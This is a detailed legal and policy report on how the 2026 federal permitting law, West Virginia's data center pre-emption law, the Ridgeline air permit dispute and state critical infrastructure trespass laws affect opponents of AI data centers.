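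The law affects opponents mostly through its general rules, including those on review time. In 2023 Congress gave agencies one year to finish a shorter NEPA study and two years for a full one. The new law exempts more projects and adds intermediate deadlines that developers can enforce in court. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) doubted that the courts would uphold some odd penalties for late agencies in the bill as introduced. One barred the head of a late agency from traveling more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the work was done.

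Bookbinder also says that a shorter review puts people at a disadvantage even if the agency reaches the same decision, because they have less time to hear about a project, raise money and persuade officials. An agency may also ignore research that comes out after it announces the study.

### Suing over a federal review

The changes to NEPA lawsuits took effect at signing. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), challengers now have 150 days to sue, down from as many as six years. The limit applies to any suit filed after the signing and seems to cover approvals from earlier years, so some people who thought they had until 2030 may already be too late.

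Bookbinder opposed the bill overall but credited its transmission and renewable energy provisions. He thinks 150 days is enough time to sue for anyone who took part in the review, because plaintiffs try to file quickly anyway. Plaintiffs now file in the federal appeals court for the region, where they need a one-page petition instead of a full complaint. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* doubted that starting in the appeals courts would always speed up cases.

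The rule on who may sue could hurt groups opposing data centers more than the deadline does. Only people who submitted comments can sue, and only over an issue they raised themselves. Under the old rule, they could sue over an issue that anyone had raised. They must also allege "direct harm". Bookbinder says the bill doesn't define the phrase, and he expects judges to use it to turn plaintiffs away. Many opposition groups are new: Data Center Watch counted more than twice as many at the end of March 2026 as at the start of the year. A group that forms after the comment period closes cannot bring a NEPA case unless one of its members commented. This rule applies only to projects whose comment period falls after December 3, 2026.

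The largest change limits what courts can do. Previously, a judge who found a NEPA study inadequate could cancel the permit, and construction would stop while the agency started over. Now the court can only send the study back to the agency, and the permit stays in force in the meantime. Courts also cannot temporarily halt work solely because of a possible NEPA violation.

In the Woodlands Park case in England, Greystoke accepted binding environmental conditions after the government had admitted its error and agreed that the court should quash the permission. In the United States, a developer whose federal study is flawed no longer has that reason to settle.

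Bookbinder concedes that even before the new law, courts had become much more reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA, because agencies usually redid the study and reached the same result. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on what a study covers, and the new law writes that deference into the statute. Opponents seldom got a permit cancelled, but the threat of it gave them bargaining power, and they have now lost that remedy.

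They can still sue under other laws. The law generally leaves remedies under statutes such as the Clean Water Act much as they were, with some exceptions, according to a memo by Arnold & Porter, a law firm hired by C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a climate policy center that supported the bill. One exception affects building sites, because courts reviewing a permit to fill wetlands can order a fix only for an "imminent and substantial danger to human health or the environment", according to Bookbinder (2026), in *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*.

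### State powers over water

Under Section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a federal agency cannot permit a project that may discharge into a state's waters until the state certifies that the project will meet the state's water-quality requirements. States have used this power to block fossil fuel projects, so industry has wanted to limit it for years.

A state that refuses must now show by clear and convincing evidence that no change or reasonable condition would make the project acceptable. Courts normally presume that an agency was right and make the challenger prove otherwise. Bookbinder objects that the law reverses this presumption only for refusals, so a developer challenging a refusal has an easier case than a neighbor challenging an approval. Arnold & Porter agrees that the higher standard will probably matter but says states can meet it. The firm also reads the law's definition of water-quality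 requirements as including the uses a state has set for a river, such as fishing.

The sources differ on whether states still review gas pipelines and transmission lines under section 401. Bookbinder says the November text exempted them, apart from minor discharges at compressor stations. Joule Post lists a nine-month deadline for states to decide on certain gas and transmission projects, which would make little sense if states no longer reviewed them. Most likely, states still review these projects but can consider much less.

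The law also makes federal approvals harder to undo. Under section 1401, an agency may not revoke, suspend or materially change a federal permit in force on or after November 6, 2026, in a way that would interfere with the project. Exceptions include court orders and action under an applicable law or regulation. Bookbinder thinks the section shields any project with a federal permit from later changes in federal law, because an agency that misjudged an exception could owe billions of dollars. Arnold & Porter thinks the exceptions are wide enough to allow ordinary regulation. No court has ruled on the question. Under either reading, opponents can expect to gain less than before from helping elect a new president, but they can still change the outcome of a pending rezoning by replacing a county board.

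### One campus and its permits

Suppose a developer buys 800 acres of farmland for a 500-megawatt AI campus. The plan includes an on-site gas plant, a pipeline to feed it, and a high-voltage line from the next state, and construction would fill two acres of wetland. The table lists the main approvals the project would need in a state that leaves zoning to its counties.

| Approval | Who decides | Where opponents can contest it | What the 2026 law changes |
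|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special use permit | County board | Public hearing, then state court | Nothing |
| Air permit for the gas plant | Usually the state environmental agency | Comment period, then a state appeal | Nothing in the state's procedure |
| Wastewater discharge permit | Usually the state environmental agency | Comment period, then a state appeal | Lasts ten years instead of five, so renewals come up half as often |
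| Permit to fill the wetland | Army Corps of Engineers | Comment period, then federal court | Shorter time to sue over the NEPA study and weaker remedies |
| Water-quality certification for the wetland permit | State agency | Ask the state to refuse or set conditions | The state needs stronger evidence to refuse |
| Interstate gas pipeline | FERC | FERC proceeding, then a federal appeals court | Same NEPA limits, and a narrower state water review |
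| Interstate power line | State utility commission, or FERC for some lines | State hearings, or FERC and a federal appeals court | FERC can approve more lines itself |

For the campus itself, only the wetland requires a federal agency's involvement. If the developer moves one building to avoid it, the server halls and the gas plant may need no federal permit. NEPA does not apply to Clean Air Act permits, so opponents may never get a federal study of the whole project, and they would not have had one before December 2026 either. If the wetland stays in the plan, the Corps may well study little beyond the two acres.

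Opponents' best chance to stop the campus is the county vote, because a refusal blocks it however quickly FERC approves the line, unless state law overrides the county. Their second-best chance is the air permit. The state decides the gas plant's emissions permit, which can be appealed at the state level, and lawyers can still raise pollution there that no NEPA case would cover.

People along the route of the power line lose the most. Until now a state commission could often hold up an interstate line for years. Liu and colleagues say states are losing the power to delay certain interstate lines, among other powers, and expect the law to speed up the lines that data centers need. Landowners could end up arguing before FERC in Washington over a line that serves a distant campus. If they did stop the line, the developer might run the campus off the grid on its own gas plant. Over the summer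 the EPA exempted such "islanded" plants from some rules on pollutants that cause acid rain.

### The case for the law and the case against it

Supporters' main argument is about the electricity grid. C2ES Action says economic modeling that it and its parent center commissioned shows more investment in clean energy, lower household bills and lower carbon dioxide emissions. The White House also claims $1.5 trillion in new energy investment, and it promises faster permits and more jobs in its fact sheet, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

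The case for limiting lawsuits rests on two studies that Joule Post describes. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that went through a full NEPA study ended up in court. Those projects took 53 months to begin operating, compared with 38 for the rest. The Breakthrough Institute looked at 387 NEPA cases that appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects, but litigation still delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years.

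These figures are fair evidence that lawsuits slow wind and solar farms, though contested projects may also be slower for other reasons, such as size or a difficult site. Agencies lost 29 percent of the energy cases, and the law now lets a project go ahead even when a court finds that its environmental study was flawed. Neither study covers data centers. Opponents of data centers win mostly at zoning boards, where NEPA is not at issue.

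Earthjustice, an environmental law group, campaigned against the bill. In *This bill will fast-track the dirty data center buildout* (2026), it accepts that the transmission provisions are important but argues that the bill gives up too much in return. It objects to quicker gas deliveries for AI data centers, threats to historic sites and the lock-in of permits it considers illegal. Sankar (2026), writing for Earthjustice in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues that without real remedies in court NEPA will be almost impossible to enforce, especially against an agency acting in bad faith. Clean Water Action's *BAAJA is Sacrificing Clean Water for a Gamble* (2026) calls the water provisions rollbacks the oil and gas industry had wanted for years. Seventeen state attorneys general also wrote to Senate leaders on November 9 about the lock-in of permits and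 the limits on state water powers.

The law's effect on emissions is the hardest part to settle. Bookbinder cites an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group that the bill's sponsors relied on. In its middle case, power-sector greenhouse gas emissions are 3 percent lower in 2040 under the bill, but that estimate leaves out the permit lock-in. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated in November that the gas plants now planned for data center sites would raise US power emissions by about 10 percent from 2025 levels if developers built them all. They won't build them all, and the two figures have different baselines. Even so, the climate benefit that supporters expect looks small beside what data centers could add, and anything in the law that speeds up gas pipelines would reduce that benefit.

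The law mostly speeds up the wires and pipes that data centers need, so Earthjustice's description of it as a fast track for data centers themselves is less convincing. Mariel Nanasi, whose group New Energy Economy is fighting an Oracle project in New Mexico, told Liu and colleagues that opponents could still block many projects and intended to do so. Democrats who won governorships in at least nine states in November had campaigned on pausing or restricting data centers.

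### Counter-drone powers for owners

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, both Republicans, introduced the Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act in Congress in 2026. The bill would let private owners of facilities designated as critical infrastructure disable or destroy drones, by methods including jamming, nets, directed energy and projectiles, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*. No federal designation of a data center now gives its owner a power to use force. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that shot one down on its own authority today could be committing a crime.

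The bill came soon after Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, asked at a conference in May how to protect data centers worth $50 billion or more from a terrorist with a $3,000 drone. Van Epps spoke mostly about chemical plants, substations and water treatment works, but Cotton said that AI data centers could qualify if the Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Energy Department, designated them as high-risk sites. As introduced, the bill has no fixed list of sectors. Homeland Security would decide which facilities qualify, so data centers would not need a sector of their own.

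Cotton points to safeguards, mainly that owners could act only against a "credible threat" to the facility. Van Epps said the department would control who had the equipment and how they used it, and that the Federal Aviation Administration and the police would also be involved. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objected to giving companies a power that belongs to the state, and warned that they could later use the precedent to justify much broader powers.

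Opponents of a data center might fly a camera drone, for instance to count the gas turbines on a site and compare the number with the air permit. The drone would be harmless, but a guard may not be able to tell. Under the bill, the company's own staff could be the first to judge whether it was a threat.

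## West Virginia's 2025 law removing local control over data centers

West Virginia's counties can no longer stop the largest data centers by refusing to rezone land. House Bill 2014, which the legislature passed in 2025 at Governor Patrick Morrisey's request, lets the state's commerce secretary certify "high impact data centers", which then don't have to follow county or city rules. The law adds no crimes or penalties, and West Virginia's law on trespassing at pipelines is a separate statute.

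HB 2014's legal effects come from certification, a priority status that pre-empts local regulation, and don't depend on the critical infrastructure label. State officials still use the label to argue for the law. The West Virginia Department of Commerce's *West Virginia Responsible Data Center Development Plan* (2026) calls data centers "critical infrastructure for the foreseeable future".

### What certification does

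A data center qualifies if its computing equipment needs at least 90 megawatts and it goes into service on or after July 1, 2025. Several buildings on different parcels can count as one data center, according to the state's summary, *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025). Under the code published by the West Virginia Legislature, a company must notify the state within 30 days of determining that its data center meets the definition. Once the company petitions for certification, the Department of Commerce has 14 days to decide (Mountain Media, *Morrisey administration undermining water protections*), which is often less time than a county needs to arrange a single zoning hearing.

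The law also created microgrid districts for data centers that make their own power. A microgrid is a local electricity network that can run separately from the main grid. A district can cover up to 2,250 acres, and its power plants may supply only the businesses inside it or the wholesale market. According to the State of West Virginia's *Certified Microgrid Development Program* (2026), the applicant must show that the district would have a significant and positive economic impact and is needed to attract at least two businesses.

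Under HB 2014, counties and cities cannot enforce regulations that limit the construction, equipping, development or expansion of a high impact data center. Insurance Journal (2025) lists noise, lighting and land use among the things they can no longer restrict. A county board therefore can't refuse to rezone the site, require a minimum distance between the buildings and a school, or limit cooling fan noise at night. The Department of Commerce's plan states that certification exempts no project from "applicable" local laws, but HB 2014 leaves few local laws that could apply. State and federal environmental laws still apply.

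The law also divides up the tax revenue from these projects:

- 50 percent goes toward cutting the state income tax
- 30 percent goes to the county where the project is
- 10 percent goes to all the state's counties
- 10 percent pays for electricity, water and wastewater projects

If a campus produced $10 million, its own county would get $3 million plus a share of the $1 million for all counties. The House committee's version of the bill gave local governments nothing, according to Insurance Journal. But Mountain Media reports that the law still takes most of the projects' property tax revenue from local taxing bodies, at an estimated cost of millions of dollars to counties and school districts. The department says that, by law, a data center cannot harm a county's budget. A county may well collect more from a campus than it did from the empty land, but much less than it would from an ordinary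 factory of the same value.

Residents may not hear about a project until late, because any information that a data center identifies as confidential business information is exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The commerce secretary must give the governor and legislature a list of certified data centers, with identifying details removed.

### Arguments for and against the law

Morrisey signed the bill at a National Guard recruiting center in Point Pleasant. The Inter-Mountain (2025) reported that he presented it as a way to use the state's natural resources, including coal. Supporters also cite competition with China over AI, construction jobs, and a provision that stops utilities from charging ordinary customers for microgrids.

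The best answer the law's defenders have to complaints about local control is that most counties weren't using it. The department says that before HB 2014, more than 50 of West Virginia's 55 counties had no way to approve, refuse or regulate a very large data center. A developer could have built in those counties without a hearing, so a state review is an improvement in principle. But the law also stops a county from adopting zoning or noise rules once a developer arrives, which is when most places discover they need them.

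Legislators argued over local control again in early 2026, when they had to approve the department's certification rules through House Bill 4983. *WV House passes new data center development rules without local control* (Coyne, 2026) reported that more than 930 residents had commented on the draft. A legislative committee added a requirement that developers disclose any "inordinate burden" on nearby property owners and explain how they would offset it, and the department can check what they say. The rules also made all petitions for data center certification confidential.

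Water was the hardest issue. Large data centers can use 3 to 5 million gallons a day, and parts of the southern coalfields already have unreliable or unsafe water. Jordan Bridges, a Republican, and Evan Hansen, a Democrat, proposed an amendment requiring developers to tell the department how much water they planned to withdraw and where. The department could have kept this information secret, but its general counsel, Garner Marks, objected, partly because the department had no staff who could assess it. A House committee rejected the amendment 12–8, and the full House later rejected a similar one from the Democrats 70–23.

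Mark Zatezalo, a Republican and the committee's vice chair, argued that such questions belonged at the permitting stage, not in the rules. But officials from the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) had told his committee that the state had no permit for large water withdrawals and that users did not have to report their plans in advance.

Two other Republicans, Henry Dillon and Chris Anders, proposed an amendment to bring back a local vote. A petition signed by 10 percent of the people living within 10 miles of a project would have forced a special election on whether to reject it. The department would also have had to tell the county commission about each proposal and publish a notice in newspapers. Jonathan Pinson, a Republican from Mason County, said the amendment would drive the whole industry out of the state. The amendment failed 87–6.

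The House passed the rules 78–16 on February 24. All nine Democrats voted no, as did seven Republicans. One of those Republicans, Laura Kimble, said colleagues had assured her in 2025 that the rules would address local control. She told the House she wasn't against data centers but objected to the Department of Commerce making decisions that belonged to communities. The rules became final in April. In June, Democratic legislators called for changes to HB 2014 itself, according to News and Sentinel's *Electric Mayhem* (2026).

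The department answered the critics with its August plan, which promised communities a voice. The plan proposed an advisory council of local officials, conservation groups, academics and industry to recommend standards for noise and for the distance between data centers and homes. The council's recommendations would not bind the department. The reporter Josephine Johnson (2026) pointed out in *Morrisey’s data center plan promises communities a voice in the process* that the plan's key principles have no legal force.

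The state has been using its new power. In September it announced a second certified data center for Mason County, Starwood Digital Ventures' Project Tamarack, which is estimated to cost $12 billion (Schulz 2026, *Second Certified Data Center Announced For Mason County*). The same month, after Google announced a data center in the town of Buffalo, neighboring Putnam County's commission passed a resolution calling on developers to pay the full cost of utilities, protect water, and reduce light and noise.

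Once a project is certified, a county can do little more than pass a resolution like that. Jordan Charbonneau lives on a Putnam County farm in the path of a gas pipeline that would power a data center in Mason County. She called the resolution "a good sign" but said the state law left her with little faith that it would mean anything (Johnson 2026, *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*).

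### The Ridgeline project in Tucker County

Residents of Tucker County, a mountain area that depends largely on tourism, were among the first to organize. In March 2025, while the bill was before the House, Fundamental Data LLC of Purcellville, Virginia, applied to the DEP for an air permit for a gas-fired power plant. Many residents learned of the application from a notice in a local newspaper, *The Parsons Advocate*. Air permit rules required the company to publish that notice, and HB 2014 has no equivalent requirement.

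Fundamental Data plans to build the project, called Ridgeline, on a reclaimed coal mine near Thomas and Davis. NPR's *Plans for a data center threaten scenic wilderness and dark skies* (2026) describes a first phase of 291 acres with about 785 megawatts of generation. The project could eventually cover 10,000 acres. Three tanks would hold 30 million gallons of diesel as backup fuel. The company's website describes the project as infrastructure for AI and cloud computing, but the permit application didn't include a data center. The DEP decided it could issue the permit without knowing who would use the power.

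Fundamental Data blacked out parts of the application, including details of the plant's layout and its turbines. The DEP received hundreds of comments, many asking it to release the missing information. In late April the DEP's lawyers told the company that some of the material might not qualify as confidential, because state rules bar anyone from hiding the types and amounts of pollution a plant will release. The company replied that the details were trade secrets and that the DEP could regulate the plant with combined figures for all the turbines, and the DEP agreed on May 12.

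The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Engineering Evaluation / Fact Sheet* instead gives the public total fuel use and total hourly emissions for the plant. Running steadily on gas, the turbines would together release 30.8 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour, or about 135 tons over a full year. A plant that could emit 100 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year faces stricter permitting as a major source. Fundamental Data avoided this by agreeing to limit the turbines' running hours, which makes Ridgeline a "synthetic minor" source.

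On the published figures, the plant could run at full output for only about three quarters of the year. Company spokesperson Casey Chapman told NPR that the facility would run "around the clock". It could do that within the limit by keeping some turbines idle or running them below full power, but residents would need details of the individual turbines to check this.

The DEP issued the permit on August 15, 2025. Tucker United, the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy and the Sierra Club appealed to the state's Air Quality Board, challenging the secrecy and the minor-source classification. Some of the redacted information came out at the first hearing, in November, according to McGovern's *Second Air Quality Board hearing held on Fundamental Data Ridgeline project*. On February 5, 2026, the board ruled against the groups on almost every issue, though it required additional monitoring (West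 Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Tucker County residents condemn Air Quality Board refusal to reclassify air permit*).

The groups went to the Intermediate Court of Appeals, where they already had a separate appeal pending over the redactions in the draft permit. Two of the court's three judges stepped aside after environmental groups raised concerns about conflicts of interest, Legal Newsline reported, and the state Supreme Court appointed replacements in June. One of Fundamental Data's lawyers was Roger Hanshaw, who was speaker of the House of Delegates when it passed HB 2014. West Virginia's legislators serve part-time and many practice law, but that probably didn't reassure people who already felt shut out.

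On August 26, 2026, the Intermediate Court of Appeals of West Virginia dismissed both appeals without considering whether the permit was lawful. State law generally sends appeals from agencies to that court, but an exception requires appeals over air permits to be filed with the Supreme Court within 30 days. The court's *Order* (2026) applied the exception to the final permit, and by then the 30 days had long passed. The judges said they would find good cause for a late appeal but could not order the Supreme Court to accept one. Fundamental Data had not disputed the groups' right to judicial review.

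In the other case, the Intermediate Court of Appeals of West Virginia's *Dismissal Order* (2026) also found that the dispute over the draft had become moot because the groups could raise the redactions when they challenged the final permit. Two days later, the groups said they would ask the courts for a hearing (West Virginia Highlands Conservancy, *Groups seek a hearing after procedural dismissals in Fundamental Data permit appeals*, 2026). By then the permit was a year old, and no court had ruled on its merits.

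HB 2014 played no part in this. The DEP wrote that the law did not affect its air permit process, and Fundamental Data has never applied for certification. The Department of Commerce tried to make the law apply on June 18, 2026, when it told the company that its plans, which the department put at 5.2 gigawatts, met the definition and that its application was overdue. According to Tony's *WV data center project pushback from state and citizens*, Chapman replied the same day that the company had broken no rule and would choose its own regulatory path. The state would also have had trouble using the threat of revoking the company's business license, because breaking an agency's rule isn't normally a ground for revocation.

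On July 1 the department backed down and accepted that Ridgeline was "still in the conceptual phase", the Moorefield Examiner reported. It also found that the company had no legal control over the land. The DEP had found the opposite when it issued the air permit, according to Mountain State Spotlight. In late August, *WV Intermediate Court dismisses environmental groups' challenges to Fundamental Data permit* (Coyne, 2026) reported that the company still had not applied.

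The pre-emption seems to cover only certified projects, so Tucker County could in theory adopt noise or land use rules that would apply to Ridgeline today. Adopting them would be a risky use of a small county's money, because the company could apply for certification later and get an answer in two weeks.

### Three grounds for secrecy

In the Ridgeline case, officials also withheld a planned data center's emissions details, citing trade secrets. The DEP did not mention infrastructure security in its explanation. A chemical plant or paper mill could have made the same trade-secret claim under the same rules.

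The federal exemptions for infrastructure security information depend on a government treating the facility as critical. They give officials little reason to withhold a data center's yearly water use or total emissions, since those figures would not obviously help a saboteur. Officials may still try to stretch the exemption, and a resident who is refused should ask which ground they are relying on.

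Trade secret protection usually depends on whether disclosure would hurt the company's business. Under West Virginia's air rules, a company must show that it has kept the information private, that others couldn't get it by legitimate means and, unless it gave the information voluntarily, that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The DEP's lawyers questioned Fundamental Data's claim before accepting it. As Mountain Media describes it, HB 2014 sets a lower standard because the data center itself identifies what is confidential.

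Developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. These generally can't override a public-records law, but they can keep a county commissioner from warning neighbors about a project in the months before any application becomes public. West Virginia's law makes these agreements less necessary, since a company can file a confidential petition directly with the Department of Commerce and may not need to tell the county anything.

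### New Mexico and Florida

New Mexico's legislature helped data centers in 2025 without removing local control. It amended an electricity grid bill to ease the state's clean energy requirements for private microgrids. The change suited Project Jupiter, the Oracle campus in Doña Ana County that New Energy Economy is fighting, because its developers planned to generate their own power. County commissioners still voted in public that September to approve up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds, which lower the project's property taxes. Opponents lost, but they could argue their case to officials they could later vote out.

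Unlike West Virginia, Florida passed a law in 2026 affirming local governments' authority over where data centers go. The law makes it harder for a developer to argue that the state's interest in data centers overrides a local zoning decision, but it doesn't require counties to refuse any project. The legislature could later pass a law like West Virginia's.

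## The model bill that spread critical infrastructure trespass laws

The state laws that can send a protester to prison for entering an industrial site grew out of an earlier fight over oil pipelines, not out of West Virginia's data center law or the federal orders on permits, which created no new crimes. In 2016 thousands of people gathered at the Standing Rock Indian Reservation, in North and South Dakota, to oppose the Dakota Access Pipeline because of its effects on indigenous communities and the environment.

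Scott Biggs, an Oklahoma state representative, introduced House Bill 1123 in February 2017, and it became law on May 3. It made entering critical infrastructure without permission a separate and more serious offense than ordinary trespass. Biggs told a House committee that "the main reason" for the bill was what protests like Standing Rock could do to pipeline construction, according to *Critical Infrastructure Bills* (2019) by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL). ICNL promotes freedom of assembly and opposes these laws. A companion act, House Bill 2128, dealt with civil liability.

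The Oklahoma acts spread through the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative state legislators and corporations that writes model bills for the legislators to introduce in their states. ALEC's members voted on a version in December 2017, according to DeSmog's *ALEC, Corporate-Funded Bill Mill, Considers Model State Bill Cracking Down on Pipeline* (2017).

Alabama passed a law against entering critical infrastructure in 2016, before Oklahoma did. Much of Oklahoma's list of facilities, including alumina refineries and steel mills with electric arc furnaces, appears almost word for word in a 2015 Texas law on flying drones over such sites (Public.Law's *Tex. Gov't Code Section 423.0045*). Oklahoma's drafters may well have worked from it, although Texas has amended its list several times since.

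### What the model bill contains

ALEC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Act* defines "critical infrastructure" as federal law does, but its offenses depend instead on a separate term, "critical infrastructure facility", which has its own list. In a state that copied this structure, a federal decision to treat data centers as critical infrastructure would not change what a protester could be charged with.

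The list has about fifteen entries, including refineries, power plants, substations and power lines, chemical factories, waterworks, gas terminals, ports and rail yards, dams, aboveground pipelines, and "wireline and wireless telecommunications infrastructure". Data centers are not on the list. A facility counts only if a fence or other barrier encloses it or if signs clearly forbid entry, so a hiker who crosses an unfenced, unmarked field above a buried pipeline should not be liable under the bill.

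The bill makes it a misdemeanor to willfully enter, without the owner's permission, property containing a listed facility. The offense becomes a felony if the person intended to damage or deface the facility, tamper with its equipment, or "impede or inhibit operations". Actually damaging, defacing or tampering with equipment is also a felony, and the bill sets no minimum amount of damage.

ALEC left the fines and prison terms blank for each state to fill in. Justia's *2025 Oklahoma Statutes* (2025) lists Oklahoma's penalties. Simple entry carries a fine of at least $1,000, six months in jail, or both. Entering with intent to damage or impede carries a fine of at least $10,000, a prison term, or both. Causing damage carries a $100,000 fine, up to ten years in prison, or both.

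An organization that conspires with an offender pays a multiple of the individual fine. Oklahoma set the multiple at ten, so the organization's fine is $1 million if the offender caused damage and at least $10,000 if the offender only trespassed. Even the smaller fine could shut down a small neighborhood group.

The model bill also lets property owners recover damages in civil court from anyone "arrested for or convicted of" trespass. A conviction is unnecessary, though the owner would still have to prove the damage. Anyone who "compensates, provides consideration to or remunerates" a trespasser can also be liable for what that person did. A group that paid a protester's bus fare might have to argue in court about whether the fare counted as compensation.

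The model bill has no savings clause for lawful protest. Louisiana's legislature added one in 2018, when it also dropped a proposed conspiracy offense.

### How closely states copied it

ICNL found that at least sixteen states had introduced critical infrastructure bills by October 2019 and seven had enacted them. Many of the bills resembled ALEC's. Later entries in ICNL's *US Protest Law Tracker* bring the number of states with such laws to at least sixteen by mid-2024.

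Montana's 2021 law is one of the closest copies of the model bill. It applies to fenced or posted facilities. Entering one is a misdemeanor with up to six months in jail, and entering with intent to impede operations is a felony with up to eighteen months in prison. Organizations pay ten times the individual fine, and people who pay trespassers can be liable for the damage.

Other legislatures cut the parts that critics disliked most. Kansas removed the penalties for "defacing" and "vandalizing", the liability for people who pay trespassers, and a provision that would have let prosecutors use the state's racketeering law. Kentucky dropped a felony for impeding a facility and kept one for tampering that makes a facility's operations harmful or dangerous. The Wyoming Legislature's *SF0074* (2018), which would have fined organizations up to $1 million, did not become law.

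Some states went further than ALEC's model bill. North Dakota's 2019 law makes interfering with construction punishable by up to five years in prison, even at a site where building has been approved but hasn't started. In 2020, Mississippi made it a crime to prevent legal access to a listed facility or its construction site, with up to seven years in prison if the loss reaches $1,000. Under North Carolina's 2023 law, anyone who willfully obstructs or impairs the services of an energy facility, including an unfinished one, can face more than fifteen years in prison and a mandatory $250,000 fine.

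According to ICNL, these laws do not require a person to enter the property. A group could therefore break them by blocking a public road to a building site, while the Oklahoma law and ALEC's model would apply only if the group crossed the property line.

ICNL's most quoted figures are much larger than sixteen because they cover every kind of law that restricts protest, including rules on campus encampments, masks, riots and blocked highways. The August 23, 2026 version of its *US Protest Law Tracker* counts 386 bills in 45 states since January 2017, of which 61 had passed and 26 were pending. The October 2025 version counted 356 bills, 55 of them enacted. In that version, 66 entries concerned infrastructure, in 28 states and Congress, and many were bills that had failed.

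### Sabotage, safety and existing law

ALEC publicly argued for the model bill on safety grounds. Its *Protecting Everyday Life Means Protecting America's Infrastructure* cites hospitals that need electricity to run incubators for newborns, and blames "reckless vandals" for putting such services at risk. It does not mention pipeline protests.

Supporters later had a better example. In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cutting power to about 45,000 customers. Legislators introduced the state's energy facility bill two months later.

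Critics reply that vandalism and trespass were already crimes. Governor Mark Dayton of Minnesota gave this reason when he vetoed a critical infrastructure bill in May 2018, and added that the existing laws were clearer. J.C. Kibbey of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said of a 2019 Illinois bill, "The things it purports to address, we already have laws for." He pointed out that the bill set no minimum amount of damage, so a protester who broke a zip tie on a gate could in theory face up to thirteen years in prison on three felony charges.

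Protesters in Illinois could already face felony charges under existing law. In 2011 Greenpeace activists climbed the smokestack of a Chicago power plant and painted "Quit Coal" on it, and eight of them were charged with felonies. The Illinois bill exempted union picketing and organizing, and a union local representing power plant workers supported it. Lydersen reported in *Critics say Illinois bill threatens to chill protest against fossil fuel interests* that 147 parties had registered in favor of the bill and 3,432 against. The bill passed the House but not the Senate.

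The critics are right that the conduct was already illegal, but a heavier penalty for sabotage that cuts off a public service still makes sense. Penalties for property crimes usually depend on the value of what was damaged, and damage to a cheap part in a substation can black out a town. Florida's 2024 law comes close to this approach. According to the Florida Legislature's final analysis of the bill, tampering is a serious felony if it causes at least $200 of damage, or an interruption that costs at least $200 to fix. That threshold is low, but it does require some harm.

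Biggs's account of why he wrote the Oklahoma bill better explains two provisions that the sabotage argument doesn't. In Florida and Arkansas, a person who walks past a sign and touches nothing can face a felony charge. ALEC's model bill penalizes intending to "impede" a facility, which can cover sitting down in front of a bulldozer.

### Whether the laws reach data centers

The answer depends on the wording of each state's law. The table compares six states, and the Florida and Indiana rows are based largely on ICNL's summaries. The penalties listed are the maximum jail or prison terms.

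| State | Data centers named? | Wording that might cover them | Building sites | Notice | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | No | Telephone switching offices, fiber optic lines, substations | Not mentioned | Fence or signs | 6 months for entry, 10 years for damage |
| Texas | No | Any structure in a system that provides telecommunications services; substations | Yes, for listed facilities | Fence or signs at most sites | 1 year for entry with intent to interrupt, 2 years for interrupting, 10 years for damage |
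| Florida | None in ICNL's summary | Telecommunications facilities, substations, "any linear asset" | None in the summary | Yes | 5 years for entry, 15 years for tampering |
| Arkansas | None in ICNL's summary | Gas pipelines; possibly some communications equipment | Yes, for pipelines | Not required outside towns | 6 years for entry, 20 years for damage |
| Alabama | The list is open-ended | Any system or asset vital to the United States | Not mentioned | Signs, or a warning from someone in authority | 1 year for entry, 10 years for interference |
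| Indiana | None in ICNL's summary | Telecommunications facilities, or anything "substantially similar" to a listed facility | None in the summary | None in the summary, but the entry must be knowing | 2.5 years for entry, 6 years for defacing |

Texas has the broadest telecommunications wording of the six. A building where phone and internet companies connect their networks would probably fit it. A campus that trains AI models is a harder case because it does not sell telecommunications, though a prosecutor could argue that its fiber links make it part of a telecommunications system. MultiState considers data centers largely included because they provide information services, but federal communications law treats those separately from telecommunications services. A court might follow that distinction, and courts often resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

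General wording in a trespass law could cover data centers more directly. Counsel Stack's copy of the Alabama law defines critical infrastructure in nearly the same words as the federal government, and the law's list of facilities "includes, but is not limited to" the named types. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular data center was vital to the country, which would be difficult for one campus among many. If the federal government gave data centers their own sector, the prosecutor could cite that decision as evidence. It would not help in Oklahoma, where the facility has to be on the list.

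Indiana's phrase "substantially similar" could be challenged as vague, because it is hard to tell whether a server building is similar enough to a telephone exchange to qualify.

These laws are most likely to apply to a data center through its power supply. All six states' laws appear to cover either electrical equipment or the gas pipelines that might feed an on-site plant. Oklahoma makes it an offense to enter "property containing a critical infrastructure facility", not only the facility itself. Someone who walks past the signs into a data center's parking lot might therefore break the law because there is a fenced substation at the far end of the property. A defendant could argue that the legislature meant to protect only the substation, but the text favors the prosecutor.

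The Texas law is narrower on this point. The Texas Legislature's *Protection of Critical Infrastructure Facilities* requires the person to be "on or in" the facility, so the parking lot would not count. It also does not penalize entry alone. The person must interrupt or damage the facility, or intend to. It is a defense that any damage was superficial, so a protester who chalks a slogan on a transformer box has a defense in Texas that Oklahoma's law does not offer. However, an organization convicted under the Texas law can be fined up to $500,000, and one that knowingly pays a person who commits an offense there can be liable for the damage.

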